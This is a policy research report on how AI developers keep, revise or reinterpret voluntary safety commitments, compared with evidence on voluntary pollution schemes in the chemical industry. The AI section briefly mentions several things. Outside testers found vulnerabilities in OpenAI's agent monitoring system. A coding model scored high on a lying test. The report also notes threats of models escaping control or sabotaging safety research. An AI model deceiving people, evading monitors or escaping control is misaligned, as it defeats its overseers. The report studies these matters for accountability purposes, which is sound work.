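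The criteria and the Seoul text set nearly the same requirement for thresholds. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. Most of the frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that publishes a framework in these terms has met its deadline, but nobody can show whether it later breaks the framework. The companies can fairly reply that nobody knows enough about future models to be more exact, and that "as appropriate" also appears throughout the Seoul text.

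A third set of grades comes from the Future of Life Institute's index, in which seven outside reviewers assess nine companies on safety as a whole. On safety frameworks, the reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D in July 2026. These grades do not closely measure whether companies kept the Seoul promise. Z.ai received a D- and Mistral an F, though neither had published a framework, and the institute says that Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. The institute also records that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice, but this is based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

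Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This may be a good objection to the overall grade, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised. All three graders put Anthropic first, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they worry about much the same dangers and reward companies for writing about them.

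### Testing access and the G7 reports

Two other promises from the same period are harder to express as a compliance rate. Computer Weekly reported that the Bletchley promise to let the British AI Safety Institute test models before release was still mostly unmet in April 2024. The Seoul text did not renew that promise in the same form. Companies agreed instead to consider evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their home governments, which for an American developer means the US government rather than the British one.

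Outside testing has since become more common, at least at some companies. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it had worked with a range of external testers. But this does not show whether companies kept the Bletchley promise, because external testers include private firms. Answering that would require checking whether the British institute had access to each company's models before their public release.

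The G7 countries had agreed a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process. On 7 February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a system for companies to report on how they apply it. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to take part, with reports due by 15 April 2025. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank.

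At least seven of the 13 (54%) filed reports. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) mentions Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI and Salesforce among the organisations whose reports the OECD had analysed by that September. The article gives only examples, so the true number may be higher, and it does not show whether all seven filed on time. Meta, xAI and Mistral had filed nothing by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but they were not among the 13 whose promises Digital Policy Alert records.

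The due date had little force because the OECD went on accepting reports on a rolling basis. The OECD states that it does not review, screen or verify the reports, though it lists participating companies on its website under a Hiroshima AI Process brand. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is not an endorsement or certification, but a customer who sees the brand could easily miss the distinction. The OECD encourages companies to update their reports every year but does not require it, so a company that filed once in April 2025 and never again would still have kept its promise.

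## Following how AI companies rewrite their own promises

A company that published a safety framework for the Paris summit was free to replace it afterwards. Finding weakened promises requires comparing the old text with the new and checking, for each change, what the company had to do before and after, what reason it gave, and whether the old clause was about to become a burden.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the Midas Project logs changes to companies' commitments, and violations of them, on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Anthropic makes its changes easier to track by keeping old versions online with a list of what changed. But Anthropic writes that list itself and can present deletions favorably. For example, it introduces the October 2024 revision, which relaxed several requirements, as "more flexible and nuanced".

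### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. That pledge did not depend on what other developers did. By July 2026 the policy had nine versions, five of them from that year.

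| Version | In force from | Pause pledge | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Same | Six months between full evaluations instead of three; no fixed list of tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Same | New danger thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Same | Weaker security standard against insiders |
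| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Public safety goals and regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Same, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Same | Power for an oversight trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Same | New wording of a biological and chemical weapons threshold |
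| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same, but with a revised trigger | Duty to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report |

When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it admitted that it had fallen short in the first year, and its page of policy updates still lists how (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic argued that the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The longer interval may well have been sensible, but it also relaxed a rule the company had just broken. Outsiders would probably never have known about the delay if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

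The May 2025 change is closer to what comparing versions is meant to catch. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, once a model could give serious help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that weapons makers were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal an unguarded one, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. The argument is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

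Version 3.0 ended the unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old pledge it put an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. As they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they work as follows:

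- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match their safety or delay until it can.
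- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race if at least one rival is careless. It would still have to publish its reasons for going ahead, and if those reasons rest heavily on what rivals are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the independent body that elects part of the board) must both approve. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

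The term "highly capable" matters as much as the competitive conditions. It covers only models that pass the threshold for automating AI research, which means roughly that they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of them. The old pledge applied to dangerous models generally. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not commit to any delay just because a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, though it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

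Anthropic also adjusted that threshold in July 2026. A model does not cross it if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic said it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its stock market listing. If that part was the research threshold, this would be the first real test of the competitor clauses.

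### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Two other leading developers had made allowances for competition in their safety commitments before Anthropic did. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from continuing to develop one whose risk remained above "high". The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep stronger safeguards than that developer.

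Under Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework, the company would hold back a model or take extra precautions if the model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025, Google added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers also adopted them, because some of the measures do little for society unless everyone applies them.

In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. The Future of Life Institute says Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

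A company can keep the halting conditions in its safety framework but add an exception that makes them ineffective. METR's December 2025 tally still listed OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having such conditions, although both had by then added provisions about competitors to their policies.

A company can also leave the text alone and interpret it generously. Gallagher reports three examples:

- In February 2026 OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.
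- The same month Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework calls for a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. Google said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run more.
- xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

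None of these companies changed the wording of its promises, so comparing versions would have shown no changes. Gallagher and the Midas Project campaign for stricter rules, and OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

### How the AI Safety Index graded the companies

The finding on pause pledges comes from the institute's July 2026 index. Seven reviewers graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

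The reviewers called the changes to the pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had undermined safety frameworks across the board. The overall grades barely reflect this, since losing one clause, even an important one, can have little effect on an average over 37 indicators. Anthropic's C+ is the same grade it received in the previous edition, in December 2025, two months before it gave up the unconditional pledge.

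Axios reported on the institute's campaigning and on Mistral's complaint about open models. Both are more relevant to the grades than to the finding about pause pledges, which readers can check by comparing the documents.

The Future of Life Institute also examined recent statements in favour of slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, every such call required several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that each could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

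### Whether a lone pause is worth promising

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher recounts that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

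Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason less to do with rivals. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a positive finding could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can undermine the tests it depends on.

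*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. It favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Critics answer that companies don't need a pledge to pause when pausing is easy, and that a promise that lapses once competition gets intense offers no assurance when a company is most tempted to cut corners. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that Anthropic had been left with "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on whether to release a model. He objects that Anthropic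 promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

The argument from competition is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, a pause by Anthropic would do little to stop those people. But if a company's own model might escape its control or sabotage its safety research, a pause removes one source of danger whatever the company's rivals do. The old pledge covered both cases, and Anthropic relaxed it for both.

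Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, where a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the unconditional pledge and added an emergency exception, much as OpenAI did in 2025. That would still be a loophole, but the company would have to announce that it was using it. Anthropic's version requires it to judge how close and how careful its rivals are, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. In theory, a promise that depends on rivals can encourage them to make the same promise, but only if each can see what the others are doing.

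The two sides agree on a good deal. Gallagher thinks the original policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and Anthropic wants third parties to judge the safety of every leading developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This last promise has no competitor clause, but it also has no test attached, and it appears in an essay that the company has no duty to update.

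### Promises with a number or a date

A promise that contains a figure is harder for a company to reinterpret, but the company can still fail to report on it. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 the leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its share. OpenAI had promised neither a yearly amount nor public accounts, so outsiders couldn't measure the shortfall, and the four-year term gave it until 2027 to make up the difference.

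Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0 of its policy, is much easier to follow. It publicly lists safety goals, most with target dates. The company describes them as goals it will openly grade itself on rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal the company has finished, changed or dropped.

| Goal | Original date | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
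|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | 15 May 2026 | New date of 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
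| Build a prototype that ties outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's Constitution, a document on how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

Six of the seven goals had fallen due by 19 October 2026. Anthropic met four of them by the original date (67%), allowing a day's grace on the security projects and a week's on the policy proposals. It met five (83%) if the extended date counts for the secure environment. The seventh goal should be left out of this rate, because counting a goal that was finished early while ignoring unfinished goals with later dates would overstate the company's record.

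Anthropic moved the May date ten days before the deadline, saying it needed the staff for a broader effort to harden its systems. The company did rewrite its promise before it was due, but readers can see the old date, the new one and the reason, and Anthropic later did the work.

The retired goal is less straightforward. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about its models' behaviour thoroughly, but admits it did so less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The lack of new findings could mean that the data were clean or that the checks were weak. In place of the retired goal, the company promises only to keep the published Constitution up to date while it considers which goals work best for this kind of research.

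Anthropic has a better claim to have met the last goal in the table. It compared an automated system with the people who had tried to get past its biological weapons safeguards for a reward. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. However, the comparison didn't cover chemical weapons, which were also part of the original goal.

All of these results are self-reported. Anthropic's policy calls for a third-party review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months describing the dangers its models pose. It has roughly kept to that schedule, publishing one in February 2026 and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in August. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published outside reviews of two sections of the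 August report.

In October Anthropic (2026) added two policy goals to the Roadmap. The first is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators, due by 15 December 2026. The second is a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. For the second, Anthropic says it will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it would break the promise only by publishing neither.

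### Letting evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to embed outside evaluators with roughly the access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm would evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it. Anthropic had acknowledged this difficulty in the announcement, and it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

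The arrangement with METR has clearer protections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, 33 days after the pledge. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish their assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR may say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive, without revealing what they hide. By its own account, Anthropic kept its pledge to let evaluators in. METR's publications will be better evidence of how much its team can see.

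The public evidence for OpenAI is thinner. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. This was a serious test, and OpenAI let outsiders publish unwelcome results. But it covered one system for three weeks, whereas an embedded evaluator stays and can follow a model from training to release.

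## Comparing members of voluntary schemes with non-members in other industries

Most of the leading Western AI developers signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so there are few comparable non-signatories to show what would have happened without them. Pollution researchers have had better data for this kind of comparison. Around 1990 the United States had two large voluntary schemes for cutting toxic emissions, with thousands of factories inside and outside them, and a law required factories to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined.

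Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required factories with at least ten employees to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, if they handle more than a set amount of it. The EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used these data instead of companies' voluntary reports because other researchers had found that firms skewed their voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts. Outsiders who score AI companies rely on similar voluntary disclosures.

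### Before and after, inside and outside

Suppose that factories whose owners joined a scheme emitted an average of 100 tonnes a year before it began and 70 tonnes afterwards. A trade association could announce a 30% cut. But if emissions from similar factories outside the scheme fell from 80 tonnes to 56, also a 30% cut, there is no sign that the scheme reduced emissions. If they fell only to 64 tonnes, a 20% cut, the scheme may have caused the other 10 percentage points of the members' cut.

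Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In a study of the chemical industry discussed below, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, set it out in an equation that amounts to this:

emissions of plant *i* in year *t* = *a*ᵢ + *y*ₜ + *b*·*X*ᵢₜ + *d*·*M*ᵢₜ + chance

Here *a*ᵢ is everything about a plant that stays the same over time, such as what it makes. The year effect *y*ₜ covers whatever affected all plants in that year, such as a new regulation or a cheaper technology. *X*ᵢₜ covers measurable factors that vary, such as the number of government inspections. *M*ᵢₜ is 1 if the plant is subject to the scheme in that year and 0 otherwise, so *d* is the scheme's estimated effect.

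The estimate is right only if, without the scheme, members' plants would have changed in the same way as non-members' plants. As in the invented scheme of 20 companies, it will overstate the scheme's effect if the firms that joined were keener to begin with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper on chemical companies, that it can also understate the effect if a scheme attracts firms that find it hard to cut pollution and join to learn from others.

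One way to correct for this is to find what economists call an instrument, something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on a given plant's pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use the circumstances of the company's other plants. If local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, they suggest, joining a scheme becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers can then compare pollution at plants that belong for such outside reasons with pollution at non-member plants.

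This method works only if cleaning up a plant in New Jersey doesn't make it easier for the same company to clean up one in Louisiana. That is a strong assumption, since a company that has paid for a cleaner process may well use it at its other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests that can detect some violations of this assumption. The method also can't be used for companies with a single plant, about a quarter of their sample. For those, they relied on other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the scheme existed.

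### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to join its 33/50 program by cutting their releases and transfers of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals. The program was named for its national goals of a 33% reduction by 1992 and a 50% reduction by 1995, both measured from 1988. Companies set their own targets, and some pledged to eliminate the chemicals entirely. The EPA said participation was "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that companies would get no leniency for joining and no extra scrutiny for declining.

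According to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*, releases and transfers had fallen by 824 million pounds, or 55%, by 1995, clearly meeting the goal of about 750 million. How much the programme itself contributed is much less clear, because the goal was a national total that included cuts by companies that never joined. In July 1991 EPA (1991) announced that the first 200 or so participants had pledged cuts of over 200 million pounds, a little more than a quarter of the goal, although more companies joined later.

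The baseline also helped, since it was three years older than the programme and cuts made between 1988 and the launch counted. Companies also knew that legal standards were coming, as Bi and Khanna noted in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, an early draft of a study discussed below.

The companies that joined were a small share of those eligible but produced a large share of the emissions, according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, published in the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future. Innes and Sam add that earlier researchers found larger firms more likely to join, partly for green marketing and partly because they feared liability.

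The first well-known attempt to correct for this was Khanna and Damon's *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999). After allowing for the kind of firm that joined, it found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in chemical firms' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also found that participants' current return on investment fell, while investors' expectations of their long-run profits rose. The short-run cost counts in the programme's favour, since a company that joined only for the publicity would have had little reason to spend money.

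Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed. They used manufacturers from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited in 1991, and followed them to 1995. Emissions did fall, but they attributed the fall to a trend that was independent of the programme. (Madhu Khanna, who wrote the 1999 study with Lisa Damon, and Neha Khanna, who wrote the 2007 study with Martina Vidovic, are different economists.)

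Much of the dispute is about the year effects in the equation above. According to Innes and Sam, Vidovic and Khanna found that the benefit in the 1999 study disappears once the model includes year effects. No company participated before 1991, and emissions were falling year after year. Researchers who don't account for that general decline can mistake it for a result of participation, because participation and lower emissions both occur in the later years.

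Chemicals being phased out by law create a similar problem. Suppose a participating plant and a non-participating plant each release 100 tonnes of chemicals, including a solvent the government is about to ban. The solvent accounts for 40 tonnes of the participant's total and 10 tonnes of the other plant's. After the ban, the participant's releases fall by 40% and the other plant's by 10%, a 30-point difference that the programme did not cause. Year effects do not correct for this, because the ban affects the two plants unequally. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving such chemicals out of the totals for every plant in every year. They have to do the same when the reporting rules change, since a plant that no longer has to report a chemical appears to have stopped releasing it.

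Shanti Gamper-Rabindran of the University of Pittsburgh designed a project to remove both distortions, according to the National Science Foundation's summary of the grant that funded it. Vidovic and colleagues list her 2006 study among those that found 33/50 ineffective.

In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) argued that earlier researchers had recorded participation too crudely, by company instead of by plant. If a company with ten plants enrols four and researchers count all ten as participants, the six unenrolled plants make any effect look smaller. Using plant-level records from 1988 to 1995, Bi and Khanna found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants, and that the difference shrank when they used company-level records.

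That is a good argument, but plant-level records have their own selection problem, since a company may enrol the plants where it had already planned cuts. Researchers still disagree even with these better records. Vidovic and Khanna also tracked participation by plant in their later work, and Vidovic and colleagues count it, too, among the studies that found the programme ineffective.

Even in the favourable findings, participants only cut faster than non-participants, so most of the 55% reduction could have happened without the programme. A review in Resources (2007) of several case studies concluded that truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement was lacking, and that voluntary programmes were hard to recommend where the aim is a major change in behaviour.

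### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own scheme, Responsible Care, has a worse record. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, set up Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. The scheme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

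The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff, but set no target level of pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that the code on pollution prevention asked for continuing reductions without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but never had, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks leave companies much the same freedom.

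King and Lenox compared members and non-members using the emissions inventory. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, based on the size of spill that triggers emergency action, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would emit, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that estimate. To measure how well known the companies were, they asked MBA students at New York University whether they recognised the names or brands.

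Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as were those that concentrated on chemicals. Members also tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. King and Lenox had predicted this, because firms with poor records have the most to gain from a scheme's cover and advice.

After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly, relative to their branch of the industry, than non-members did. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends almost entirely on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it would probably have missed a real difference. They advise caution in claiming that the scheme did harm, and are more confident that it did not help.

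The other comparison, which goes back to 1987, is more informative. Before the scheme began, members and non-members were cutting their emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards, the yearly rate of improvement rose by roughly 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. This makes a lasting difference between the groups a less likely explanation for the later gap, although three years of earlier data is a short history to judge by.

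King and Lenox offer an interpretation more favourable to the scheme, that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and neighbours to the companies that stayed out. Non-members would then be a poor guide to what would have happened without the scheme. The threat of regulation also makes them a poor guide, because a new law would have covered everyone and non-members had as much reason as members to try to prevent it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. And 33/50 was running for most of the same period and covered some of the same chemicals, but the model has no variable for it.

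Even so, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. A spokesman could have quoted that figure accurately while giving the impression that the scheme caused the decline.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the evidence against Responsible Care needed better statistics, because King and Lenox had not fully corrected for the decision to join and had estimated the size of plants in earlier years from a production figure that companies reported unreliably. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger said that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report this figure as 0.8, 8 or 80.

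In their working paper, the raw averages show that toxic air pollution per employee, weighted by danger, fell by 11.8% a year at Responsible Care members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6% a year at other plants. Once they allowed for plant size, earlier pollution, branch of industry, neighbourhood and the decision to join, members did no better on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher than it would have been outside the scheme.

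The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reports a worse result. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel three to four years of the usual decline. The estimate changed a good deal between versions, as did the sample and what was being estimated, so relying on the exact figure would be unwise. Neither version supports the idea that members cleaned up faster because they had promised to.

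### After the auditors arrived

In 2002 the association announced that members would have to pass audits by independent, accredited firms. The system started in 2005. Members had to complete their first audit by the end of 2007 and must renew their certificates every three years. This change is close to an experiment on verification, because what members promised stayed broadly the same.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants before and after 2005 with other chemical plants over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents, and also found no statistically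 discernible effect.

| Study | Data | Outcome | Result for members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–96 | Toxicity-weighted emissions | Slower improvement, but not significantly so when each firm is compared with itself |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Toxic emissions | No discernible change after certification |
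| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents | No significant change after certification |

One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a management system with goals and procedures and could show progress, but did not hold it to an emissions standard. Another is that the law had come to require most of what companies had promised, so those already complying with it had little left to improve. Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft cites an estimate that government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

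The studies may also have missed an effect of certification. Members knew from 2002 that they would be audited, and any company that cut its emissions in advance would have lowered them in the "before" period, making certification look less effective than it was. Plant emissions also vary a lot from year to year, because companies tend to cut them in large steps when they install new equipment, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

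Certification has a somewhat better record elsewhere. The association modelled its audits on those for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic studies of that standard. Both found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others did, but King and others (2005) found no correlation between certification and reductions. Companies sought ISO 14001 certification by choice, whereas every Responsible Care member had to be certified, so plants with ISO certificates may have been keener to cut emissions to begin with. Both favourable studies tried to allow for this.

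Andrew King was more hopeful about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he wrote that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have helped to bring in the auditors, but the two studies of what happened next don't show that pollution or accidents fell as a result.

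### Pooling the studies

Darnall and Sides (2008) combined the results of nine studies published between 1999 and 2007 in a meta-analysis. They counted only objective, measurable changes, such as those in pollution, recycling or time spent out of compliance with the law, and excluded what companies said about themselves. *Study* (2008), an article in the trade magazine *Environmental Protection*, reports that the results were disappointing. Darnall told the magazine that some companies "aren't really adhering to the goals" while receiving credit for taking part.

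She also blamed the programmes' goals. A participant can meet weak requirements while a company outside the programme sets itself a harder target and does better. In her view, specific and challenging goals lead to higher performance. Responsible Care fits this view, since it left each company to decide how much to cut. But 33/50 had a very specific goal, with a percentage, a baseline and a date, and researchers still disagree about whether it made a difference.

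Nine studies is a small number, given that the United States had more than 200 such programmes at national and regional level alone. Researchers have evaluated only a handful of these programmes, mostly those with good data. Combining studies also doesn't correct a flaw they share. If several of them compared keen companies with reluctant ones, or troubled companies with clean ones, the pooled figure will contain the same error and look more certain than it is.

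## Following dated industry targets to their due date

A researcher can pick a year, find every target that companies said they would reach by then, and record whether each company met its target, missed it, replaced it or stopped mentioning it. This method needs only a list of promises, so it is simpler than comparing members of a scheme with non-members, which takes years of data on both groups that few industries have.

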